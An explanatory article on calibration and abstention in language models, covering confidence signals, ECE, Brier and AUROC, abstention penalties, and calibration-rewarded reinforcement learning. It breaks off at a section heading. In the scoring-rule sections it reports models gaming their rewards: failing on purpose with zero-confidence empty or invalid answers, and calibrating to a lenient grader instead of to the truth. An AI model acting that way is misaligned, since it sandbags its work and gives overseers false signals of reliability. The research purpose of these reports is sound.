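# Whether training language models to abstain and to optimise proper scoring rules makes them reliably calibrated

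## What calibration and abstention mean and how they are measured

A large language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and its wrong answers read as fluently as its right ones. Calibration is how closely the confidence attached to a model's answers matches the share of those answers that are right. If a model is calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Abstention means declining to answer, for example with "I don't know". Calibrated confidence makes it possible to answer when the chance of being right is high enough for the purpose and to abstain otherwise.

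During training, developers can reward a model for abstaining when its answer would probably be wrong, or score its stated confidence with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives the best expected score for honest probabilities. Researchers disagree about how much this training achieves. Some hold that the right reward produces calibration, some that trained calibration lasts only while the questions resemble those used in training, and some that a component outside the answering model should set the confidence. Much of the disagreement depends on measurements, and the common measures can rank two models in opposite orders.

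*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition of calibration from Dawid's 1982 account of a weather forecaster. The forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other probability. Calibration is a property of groups of answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a model that states 70% confidence on every question and gets 70% of them right is perfectly calibrated, even though its stated confidence doesn't help anyone tell the right answers from the wrong ones.

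### Where the confidence comes from

A rain forecast comes with a number. An answer from a language model does not, and researchers have several ways of getting one.

*Answer-token probabilities.* At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Longer answers get smaller products, so researchers often use the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The result measures how likely the model was to write those words, which can differ from how likely the answer is to be true, because a correct answer with several common phrasings has its probability split among them.

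*P(True)* is the probability that a model gives to "true" when it is shown a question with a proposed answer and asked whether the answer is correct. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic proposed this method in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compute P(True) by subtracting the model's raw score for the token "False" from its raw score for "True" and passing the difference through the logistic function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1.

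Stated confidence is the probability of being right that the model writes along with its answer, such as "Confidence: 80%". Users can read this number without access to the model's internals.

One measure of confidence is agreement between repeated samples. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in the generation, and its confidence is the share of runs that end in the same answer. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) gives the intuition that "confident models should yield stable answers". This method also gives full confidence to a misconception that the model repeats on every run.

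These numbers can differ widely for the same answer. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, compared three of them on trivia questions put to GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.07 for stated confidence, 0.14 for agreement between ten samples and 0.16 for P(True). This ordering may not hold for other models or prompts. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested five open models on four datasets. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when measuring token probabilities. Mean token confidence was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change reversed whether stated confidence or token confidence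 was better calibrated. A claim that a model "is calibrated" therefore means little unless we know which signal the researchers measured and after which prompt.

### Ten answers and the standard measures

Suppose a model answers ten questions, five with confidence 0.9 and five with confidence 0.5. Three of the answers given with confidence 0.9 are right, as are two of those given with confidence 0.5.

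The most widely reported measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total number of answers. Accuracy is 0.6 in the 0.9 bin, a gap of 0.3, and 0.4 in the 0.5 bin, a gap of 0.1. Each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.20. Confidence exceeds accuracy in both bins, so the model is overconfident.

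The Brier score, which doesn't require bins, is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. At 0.9 confidence, the squared difference is 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one. At 0.5, it is 0.25 either way. The squared differences for the ten answers add up to 2.90, so the Brier score is 0.29.

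AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures only how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The ten answers give 25 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has higher confidence in 9 pairs, the two tie in 12, and the wrong answer has higher confidence in 4. The AUROC is therefore (9 + 6) / 25 = 0.60, slightly better than the 0.50 expected by chance.

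Abstention is measured by coverage, the share of questions the model answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers. If the model answers only when its confidence is above 0.75, its coverage is 50% and its selective risk is 40%. Neither number means much alone, because a model can lower its selective risk by answering fewer questions.

To combine them one has to decide what an error costs. Terven and colleagues fix a threshold t, the chance of being right above which answering is worth more than abstaining. A right answer then earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, and an abstention earns nothing. The average score per question works out as

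$$\text{coverage} \times (1 - \text{selective risk} - t)$$

With t = 0.75, the example model scores 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.75) = −0.075, while a model that always abstains scores 0. The example model falls below this baseline even though it discards the less accurate half of its answers, because it is right on only 60% of the answers for which it states 90% confidence.

### Calibration is not discrimination

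If the same model instead states a confidence of 0.5 on all ten questions and still gets five right, its confidence matches its accuracy and the ECE is 0. The Brier score is 0.25, better than the original 0.29. Both measures have improved, but the model's confidence no longer helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so the AUROC is 0.50.

Calibration and discrimination are separate properties. Discrimination is the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, and a perfect ECE is compatible with having none of it. The Brier score mixes the two, and a decomposition due to the meteorologist Allan Murphy shows in what proportions. In the notation of Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*:

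$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(P_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(a_k - \bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

Here $P_k$ is a confidence level, $a_k$ is the accuracy of the $n_k$ answers at that level, and $\bar a$ is the accuracy over all $N$ answers. Reliability is the squared calibration error. Resolution measures discrimination and grows as the accuracies at different confidence levels move apart. Uncertainty depends only on $\bar a$. For the ten answers, the sum is 0.05 − 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.29. Some papers, including *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021), merge the last two terms into one called refinement, which gives 0.05 + 0.24.

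Siegert also shows that each term is a difference between two Brier scores. Replacing each confidence level with the accuracy observed at that level, so that 0.9 becomes 0.6 and 0.5 becomes 0.4, lowers the Brier score from 0.29 to 0.24. This drop of 0.05 is the reliability term, the part of the score that relabelling alone can remove. A constant forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25, and the 0.01 difference between that and 0.24 is the resolution. Fitting a relabelling of this kind on labelled examples is called recalibration. It does not change AUROC as long as it keeps the order of the confidence levels.

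| Confidence on the ten answers | ECE | Brier | Reliability | Resolution | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on five, 0.5 on five | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| Recalibrated: 0.6 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 every time | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 on every right answer, 0.3 on every wrong one | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The last row is the reverse case, with perfect discrimination but the worst calibration in the table. It also has by far the lowest Brier score. Such cases are why *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2025) lists "a low Brier score indicates good calibration" among the common errors. The row also shows a weakness of ECE, which is that it depends on how the answers are binned. If all ten answers go into a single bin, the overconfidence on the wrong answers cancels the underconfidence on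 the right ones, and ECE drops from 0.30 to 0.

Real data can come close to both extremes. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, asked a small open model for a stated confidence with each of 10,705 answers, about 81% of which were right. The stated confidence had a respectable ECE of 0.07, but the model used only eight different values, mostly near its average accuracy, and the AUROC was 0.57. They also trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activations, which had an ECE of 0.22 and an AUROC of 0.88. Recalibration cut the classifier's ECE to 0.006, but no relabelling of the stated confidence values could have supplied the discrimination they lacked. When they required 95% accuracy among accepted answers, they could accept 62% of answers using the classifier and none using the stated confidence. They tested only one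 model, with two billion parameters, almost entirely on questions about a supplied passage. The size of the contrast may therefore differ in larger models, but a low ECE can accompany nearly useless confidence in those too.

For training, the Brier score has an advantage over ECE in spite of mixing two things. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning a score for probability forecasts whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probability. If the true chance of being right is p and the model states q, the expected Brier score is

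$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

and only q = p makes the first term vanish. On the five answers with accuracy 0.6, stating 0.9 costs 0.33 on average and stating 0.6 costs 0.24. ECE gives no such incentive, since a model can bring it to zero by stating its average accuracy every time.

### What training does to confidence

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The usual training loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, is a proper scoring rule. Kalai and colleagues use this to argue that pretraining tends towards calibration. If scaling the model's high probabilities up or down would lower the loss, training has not reached a minimum. They reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, where the pretrained model was well calibrated and the version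 after reinforcement learning was not. The argument applies only to token probabilities, not to a percentage that the model writes out in words.

Supervised fine-tuning usually comes next. Developers pair each prompt with a fixed target response and adjust the model's weights to make those responses more probable. To teach abstention, they can find questions that the model tends to get wrong and make "I don't know" the target. Stated confidence is harder to teach because nobody can write down the correct percentage for a single answer. *ConfTuner* (2025) deals with this by applying a proper scoring rule to the probabilities of the confidence tokens, so that the loss is lowest when the model gives the most probability to the token nearest to its true chance of being right.

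Reinforcement learning trains a model without a target text. The model generates several responses to a prompt, a program or another model scores each one, and the update makes the responses that scored above average more probable. This directly affects token probabilities and agreement between samples. Suppose a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, and these percentages match each answer's chance of being right. If training rewards right answers, the model earns the most by always giving the first answer. The probability of that answer therefore moves towards 100%, while its chance of being right stays at 60%. Tian and colleagues describe the same effect in training on human preferences, which shifts probability to the preferred answer instead of matching how often each answer is right.

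The standard reward for reasoning tasks depends only on correctness, which adds a second problem. It gives 1 for a right answer and the same lower amount, usually 0, for a wrong answer or an abstention. If that amount is 0, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 on average and "I don't know" scores nothing, so guessing is at least as good as abstaining, however poor the odds. Many benchmarks grade the same way. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although o4-mini was wrong more than three quarters of the time and GPT-5-mini, which often abstained, made far fewer errors. Stated confidence has no effect on a correctness-only reward, so training with it does not reward the model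 for stating its confidence accurately.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested correctness-only training on questions that require combining several passages, with some of the passages removed. The training raised a seven-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 40% to 63%. The ECE of its stated confidence fell from 0.53 to 0.37, but this reflects the higher accuracy rather than better confidence estimates. Its AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.50, and its Brier score after training was 0.37. A model that stated 100% confidence in every answer and was right 63% of the time would have exactly the same ECE, AUROC and Brier score.

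Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, show that this confusion is widespread. If a model always states confidence q and has a lower accuracy a, its ECE is q − a, so every gain in accuracy counts as a gain in calibration. They suggest comparing two models only on questions that both got right or both got wrong, or reweighting the answers until the accuracies match. Under these controls, the model that had looked better calibrated was often the worse calibrated of the two. Damani and colleagues' data contain a rough control of this kind, because the same training left average accuracy on six other datasets nearly unchanged, at 53% to 54%. ECE on those datasets rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

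### Questions the model cannot answer and questions nobody can

All the measures so far are based on the assumption that each question has a right answer, which the model either finds or does not. For example, a person's birthday has a right answer even if the model never learned it, and a larger model or a web search might supply it. Other questions have no right answer for anyone. The benchmark *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko et al., 2025) covers six situations that call for abstention: the answer is unknown, the question rests on a false premise, the facts may have changed since training, the answer depends on personal opinion, the accompanying text lacks a needed detail, or the user's intent is unclear.

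A language model's confidence in its answer tends to predict whether the answer is right better than whether the question is answerable. In principle one number could serve for both, because a calibrated model should give near-zero confidence to any answer to an unanswerable question if all such answers count as wrong. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested five open models on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions, using their token probabilities as the measure of confidence. A simple classifier on this confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84, but answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67. On 1,000 real questions from an internet forum, half of which rested on a false premise, the range was 0.50 to 0.58, which is close to chance, so the models answered questions with a false premise about as confidently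 as sound ones.

The models' internal activations contained some information about which questions were unanswerable. A classifier using these activations scored 0.97 or more on the first set of questions. Wagner cautions that a classifier using only the words of the question scored 0.87 there, so most of that success probably reflects how the benchmark phrases its unanswerable questions. On the forum questions, where wording helped much less, the activation classifier scored 0.69 to 0.73. Asking a model directly whether the premise was sound worked less well, scoring 0.67 at best.

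Evidence about one kind of abstention is therefore of little use for judging the other. Terven and colleagues test only questions that have reference answers, so their results concern gaps in the model's knowledge. AbstentionBench has the opposite limitation because it sorts questions only into answerable and unanswerable. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) notes that these categories don't account for questions that are answerable but beyond a particular model, such as a very hard mathematics problem. If a model sensibly abstains on such a problem, the benchmark counts this as declining a question it should have answered. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that whether a question has an answer is the same for every model, but whether a model can find that answer has to be established for each model separately, and again after each round of training.

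## The view that the right reward makes calibration the best policy

Researchers who hold this view attribute overconfidence to bad incentives. Developers train and select language models by their scores, and most of those scores reward guessing. These researchers argue that if developers switch to a score that a model maximises by being honest, ordinary training on that score will also produce calibration. Their case rests mainly on a few short proofs, some much older than language models.

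### Why accuracy grading rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues compare a language model to a student taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so the student can only gain by guessing. They prove that abstaining is never the best response when the grader gives every response 1 or 0, gives every abstention 0 and accepts at least one of the possible answers. Whatever the model has learned, at least one answer must then have a chance above zero of being accepted. The expected score of that answer equals its chance of being accepted, while the expected score of "I don't know" is zero.

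The proof doesn't depend on how the model works. If someone's birthday appears nowhere in the training data, a model that names a random date still scores about 1/365 of a point on average. A search engine helps when it finds the date, but when the search fails, guessing still raises the model's expected score.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 points for being unhelpful, while a fair reply with factual errors might get 5 or 6. Developers use such scores to choose training data, architectures and algorithms, so the incentive to guess affects those choices as well as the reward in any one training run. Kalai and colleagues therefore doubt that more tests for hallucination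 (confident, plausible falsehoods) will help much. A model that abstains when unsure would do well on those tests, but on most leaderboards it would still score below an otherwise identical model that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues attribute some falsehoods to pretraining rather than grading. Pretraining produces them even if the training text contains no errors, because many facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. In a simplified setting, they prove that a pretrained model's hallucination rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. But this bound applies to a model whose output probabilities match its training text, and later training can break that match by making the model abstain, so they reject the claim that hallucinations are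 inevitable.

One consequence, according to Kalai and colleagues' *Nature* article, is that a model that has stopped hallucinating should be poorly calibrated as a predictor of text. Its probabilities for whole responses would not match how often such responses occur in the training data. The model's confidence can still match the share of its answers that are right.

### Penalties that make abstention worthwhile

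To remove the incentive to guess, one can make a wrong answer cost more than an abstention. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the model's best answer has a chance p of being right, answering earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The average score for answering is positive only when p, the chance of being right, is greater than the threshold t, so the model should answer above the threshold and abstain below it. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An answer with a 60% chance of being right then scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so abstaining is better. An answer with a 90% chance scores 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6 on average. Setting t to 0 removes the penalty and restores ordinary accuracy grading. The scores that Terven and colleagues use to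 measure abstention follow the same rule, with every value multiplied by 1 − t.

Engineers worked out this rule for machines that read characters. Chow (1957) treated recognition as a problem of statistical inference and assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions to find the best system. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits a 1970 paper by Chow with the cost-based model of a classifier that may decline to classify.

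Kalai and colleagues also propose stating the penalty in the prompt, using "open rubric" questions that give the threshold and the points for each outcome. Earlier researchers had penalised language models for errors but had mostly left the penalty out of the question. Kalai and colleagues cite precedents in human exams, including India's JEE and NEET entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT, which penalised wrong answers and explained the penalty in the instructions.

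Stating the penalty in the prompt also allows a single model to be the best at every threshold. If the penalty is hidden, which model scores best depends on its size, with heavier penalties favouring models that abstain more. If the penalty is stated, the same model can adjust how often it abstains. Kalai and colleagues use the term behavioural calibration for answering exactly when the chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold. Anyone can test for it by comparing accuracy and error rates at different thresholds, without asking the model for a probability.

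Kalai and colleagues prefer this to a stated confidence for two reasons. A probability can sound absurd in conversation, as when someone gives a birthday and adds that they are 1/365 certain of it. Stating a confidence also doesn't remove the false answer. They note that a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error, yet it still gives false answers to readers who may ignore the warning.

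An open rubric reversed the accuracy ranking of the two OpenAI models in the earlier SimpleQA example. Under the usual grading, o4-mini scored 20.6% and GPT-5-mini scored 16.0%, with GPT-5-mini abstaining on 63% of the questions. When the prompt told both models that abstaining earned nothing, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, against 20.2% for o4-mini. GPT-5-mini had trailed only because it abstained so often when the original prompt didn't tell it to guess.

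Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state a confidence threshold. A developer must therefore decide how much harm an error does, which varies with the question. An invented expansion of an acronym does little harm, while an invented weight limit for a lift could injure someone. A single penalty for all wrong answers also ignores differences in severity within one topic, such as whether the invented limit is too high or too low. The open rubric makes a test's scoring clear, but it doesn't determine which threshold a deployed model should use by default.

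### From one threshold to a stated probability

Training with a single threshold gives a model little reason to estimate its chances precisely. At t = 0.75, a model should answer whether its chance of being right is 76% or 99%, and abstain whether it is 10% or 70%. *A Pragmatist's Guide to Epistemic Utility* (Levinstein, 2017) shows that one such decision yields a scoring rule that is "merely proper". An honest probability gets the best expected score, but so does any other probability on the same side of the threshold. A developer must give weight to every threshold to make the honest probability the unique best report.

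Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used this idea at ByteDance's AI research division, Seed, in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*. They first gave the model a random threshold with each question, but the threshold hardly affected when it abstained. They then had the model state a confidence q with each answer, and based its reward on how well it would have done across all thresholds if it had used q to decide whether to answer.

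The rescaled rewards are 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong answer and 2t − 1 for an abstention, where t is the confidence threshold. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it has an expected reward of 2p − 1. This exceeds 2t − 1 exactly when p exceeds t, so the rule for answering is unchanged. The rescaled rewards stay between −1 and 1, whereas the original penalty for a wrong answer, t/(1 − t), grows without limit as t approaches 1.

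A model that states confidence q counts as answering at every threshold up to q and as abstaining at every threshold above it. Let v be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If all thresholds are equally likely, the average reward is

$$\int_0^q (2v-1)\,dt + \int_q^1 (2t-1)\,dt = 2qv - q^2$$

Because v is either 0 or 1, v² equals v, and the result can be rewritten as

$$2qv - q^2 = v - (q-v)^2$$

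The right-hand side is one point for a correct answer minus the Brier penalty on the stated confidence. Rewarding good abstention at every threshold is therefore equivalent to rewarding correct answers and penalising inaccurate confidence. For example, a model that states a confidence of 0.8 earns 0.96 if it is right and −0.64 if it is wrong.

The thresholds also show what a model loses by being overconfident. Suppose it states a confidence of 0.9 in an answer that has only a 60% chance of being right. It correctly answers at thresholds below 0.6 and correctly abstains at thresholds above 0.9. Between 0.6 and 0.9 it answers when it should abstain, and loses 2(t − 0.6) at each threshold t. Averaged over all thresholds, the loss is (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09, which is also how much the overstatement adds to the expected Brier score.

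The link holds well beyond the Brier score. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, gave a method for comparing forecasters that includes all proper scoring rules and all simple decisions between two options as special cases. In Levinstein's version of the theorem, one chooses a weight m(t) for each threshold, which reflects how likely a decision at that threshold is and how much depends on it. The penalties for stating q are then

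$$S(q,1)=\int_q^1 (1-t)\,m(t)\,dt \qquad S(q,0)=\int_0^q t\,m(t)\,dt$$

When the answer is right, S(q,1) adds up the losses at thresholds above q, where the model would have withheld it. When the answer is wrong, S(q,0) adds up the losses at thresholds below q, where the model would have given it. The resulting scoring rule is always proper, and if almost every threshold has positive weight, the honest probability is the only optimum. With some generalisation, the method yields every proper scoring rule of practical interest.

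A constant weight of 2 gives the penalties of the Brier score, (1 − q)² and q². A weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), which is largest near 0 and 1, gives those of the logarithmic score, −ln q and −ln(1 − q). Developers also use this score, known as log loss, in pretraining.

Choosing between proper scoring rules means choosing which decisions matter. In Levinstein's example, a homeowner buying fire insurance should make very different decisions at a 1% risk and a 0.01% risk. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs accuracy mainly in the middle of the range. An ideal model would report honestly under any of these rules, but if a model can't avoid some errors, training will push hardest to reduce them where the chosen rule puts the most weight.

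### A reward for right answers and honest confidence

Damani and colleagues reached the same reward from the other direction, by adding a Brier penalty to the standard reward for correctness. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence between 0 and 1. The reward is

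$$R = v - (q-v)^2$$

One might worry that the two terms conflict. A model can avoid the Brier penalty entirely by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that this never pays under their reward. Their theorem has two parts:

- For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the answer's chance of being right.
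- Among answers with honest confidence, the expected reward is highest for the answer most likely to be right.

The proof takes one line of algebra. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the correctness term is worth p on average. The expected Brier penalty, as derived earlier, is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so the expected reward is

$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The term (q − p)² is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so the model does best by reporting q = p. Its expected reward is then p², which increases with p. An answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09, while the deliberately wrong answer earns 0. Misreporting confidence only lowers the expected reward, so it cannot make the weaker answer score higher than the stronger one reported honestly.

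The guarantee no longer holds without the correctness term. If the reward is only the negative Brier score, a model that reports its true probability p of being correct receives −p(1 − p) on average, which is −0.24 at p = 0.6. It can raise this to 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on that reward alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero.

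The combined reward changes how much a model gains from improving. Raising the chance of a right answer from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to a correctness-only reward but only 0.0075 to the combined reward, p². Raising it from 85% to 90% adds 0.05 to the first and 0.0875 to the second. The same answers maximise both rewards, but RLCR gives a weaker incentive to improve on questions that the model nearly always gets wrong.

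RLCR also gives the model no reason to abstain, because an answer with honestly stated confidence earns at least zero on average. The user or the surrounding software has to reject answers whose stated confidence falls below a threshold. Unlike with training at one threshold, anyone can change this threshold later without retraining the model.

A related proof covers the *ConfTuner* loss for supervised fine-tuning, which averages the squared error over all the confidence values the model might write, from 0 to N:

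$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{N} w_i\left(v-\frac{i}{N}\right)^2$$

Here wᵢ is the probability that the model assigns to the token for confidence level i/N. If the answer has probability p of being right, each token contributes (i/N − p)² + p(1 − p) to the expected loss, weighted by wᵢ. So if p is 66.7% and the confidence levels are whole percentages, the expected loss is lowest when the model always writes "67".

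### Why the logarithmic score breaks the guarantee

The logarithmic score is proper, so it also makes honest confidence optimal for any given answer. But if developers simply substitute it for the Brier score in RLCR, the best answer may no longer earn the most. With honest confidence, the expected reward becomes

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

At p = 0.5, the expected reward is 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19. An answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, earns 0. The model therefore does better by deliberately answering wrongly than by making an honest attempt with an even chance of being right.

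| Chance of being right, stated honestly | Correctness plus Brier | Brier alone | Correctness plus log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 0.06 | −0.19 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.19 |
| 75% | 0.56 | −0.19 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With the logarithmic score, an honest attempt has a higher expected reward than a deliberate error only when its chance of being right exceeds about 65%. Below about 27%, the expected reward of an honest attempt falls as its chance of being right rises.

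Damani and colleagues derive a general condition for avoiding this. Suppose a right answer earns a bonus λ and the scoring rule subtracts a penalty S(q,v). When the model reports honestly, a small increase in p changes the expected reward at the rate

$$\lambda - \bigl[S(p,1) - S(p,0)\bigr]$$

After a model states confidence p, the scoring rule's penalty for a right answer minus its penalty for a wrong one is large when p is low, because the model has rated a right answer unlikely. If the bonus for a right answer is at least as large as this difference for every p, a right answer never earns less reward than a wrong one given with the same confidence. For the Brier score the difference is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is just enough. For the logarithmic score it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite bonus is enough.

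To test the prediction, Damani and colleagues built a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from a set of five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer with zero confidence. A model trained with the Brier version of the reward predicted 34.4% of the draws correctly and had an ECE of 0.02. With the logarithmic version, the model gave the invalid answer nearly every time, and its accuracy, ECE and Brier score were all zero.

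The failure doesn't occur on every task. On questions that require combining several passages, the model trained with the logarithmic version reached 59.5% accuracy, against 62.1% with the Brier version, and showed no sign of failing on purpose. Damani and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on the data and the model's size. The guessing game was designed to be hard, so a good attempt usually had a low chance of success, and the prompt suggested the invalid answer as an option. A model that has to discover deliberate failure for itself may never try it often enough for training to reinforce it.

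Developers who want the logarithmic score's heavier penalties for extreme errors can use a bounded version. Wu and colleagues derive one by averaging their abstention reward over thresholds between ε and 1 − ε, for a small ε, with more weight near both ends. Confidence values outside this range are treated as its nearest end. Apart from a constant and an overall scale, the reward is the logarithmic score plus a bonus of ln((1 − ε)/ε) for correct answers, which is exactly the bonus that Damani and colleagues' condition requires over that range. With ε = 0.01, the bonus is about 4.6. On Wu and colleagues' scale, an honest answer at even odds then earns about 0.35 on average, compared with 0 for an answer that is certain to be wrong and is given with zero confidence.

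This construction works because, at any single threshold, a model that chooses correctly between answering and abstaining never does worse when its chance of being right goes up, so the same is true of an average over thresholds. This threshold argument does not apply to the unbounded logarithmic score, because that score's weights near 0 and 1 add up to infinity and no probability distribution over thresholds can produce it.

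### What the proofs assume

The theorems identify the policy with the highest expected reward, but they don't guarantee that training will reach it. A real training run makes a limited number of updates to a model of limited capacity, using a sample of questions and responses. For example, when Wu and colleagues tried training with stated thresholds, the reward made it optimal to abstain more as the threshold rose, but the model didn't learn to do so.

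A model near the optimum may still abstain poorly. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. In the example with t = 0.75, a model that estimates a 90% chance of being correct will answer, because its estimate implies an average score of 0.6. If the true chance is 60%, the average score is actually −0.6, and abstaining would have been better.

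The proofs also count an answer as right whenever the grader accepts it. Suppose a grader accepts every right answer but also one in five wrong ones. An answer with a 50% chance of being right then has a 60% chance of being accepted, so the model maximises its expected reward by stating 60% confidence, which is calibrated to the grader's decisions rather than to the truth. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that language-model graders sometimes accept long, incorrect solutions even in mathematics. Damani and colleagues found that grading errors could make training on mathematics unstable, and limited their training set to problems with numerical answers, which a program can check almost perfectly. Many requests to deployed models have no comparable check.

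Damani and colleagues point out that once a model has given its answer, the answer is either right or wrong, so in one sense its "true chance of being right" is already 1 or 0. The uncertainty comes from the limits of what the model can work out. If a model cannot tell some questions apart, it has to give them all the same confidence, and its reward is highest when that confidence equals the share of them it gets right in training.

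That share depends on the mix of questions. *ConfTuner*'s proof, for example, assumes that all training examples come independently from a single distribution. Suppose a model is trained on equal numbers of two kinds of question that it cannot tell apart, and gets 90% of one kind right and 30% of the other. Its best policy is to state 60% every time, which is perfectly calibrated over the training questions. If its users then ask only the harder kind, it will still state 60% but be right only 30% of the time.

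## The view that calibration holds only for data like the training data

The model in the last example was perfectly calibrated over its training questions as a whole, but badly overconfident on half of them. Researchers who doubt that trained calibration holds on different data expect this to happen often, because the proofs guarantee calibration only on average over the training questions.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, show how calibration depends on the questions. Let f(x) be the model's confidence on question x, let v be the outcome (1 or 0) as before, and let κ be any relabelling of the confidence levels. For a loss ℓ such as the Brier score, they prove that confidence is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling lowers the average loss:

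$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\bigl[\ell(v,f(x))\bigr] \le \mathbb{E}_{D}\bigl[\ell(v,\kappa(f(x)))\bigr]\quad\text{for every }\kappa$$

Recalibrating a perfectly calibrated model can't lower its loss. That loss can still be far above the lowest possible value, so calibration doesn't require perfect training. But both averages are over D, the distribution that the questions come from. With a different D, a relabelling that would have raised the loss in training may lower it.

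Training can fail to meet the condition even on D. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve by minimising log loss. Half of their examples have outcome 0 and inputs spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the other half have outcome 1 and inputs spread evenly between −1 and 3. Between −1 and 1 the two outcomes are equally likely, so the true probability there is 0.5 throughout, but the fitted curve keeps rising. The curve is therefore miscalibrated, although logistic regression could have produced a flat line at 0.5, which would have been perfectly calibrated.

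Błasiok and colleagues expect large neural networks to do better, because a few extra layers can represent most simple relabellings and training should already have made such easy improvements. Their argument requires the loss on the training examples to match the loss on new examples from the same distribution. They consider that reasonable for language models trained on each text only once. It is less certain for reinforcement learning on a limited set of questions.

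### Three ways the questions can change

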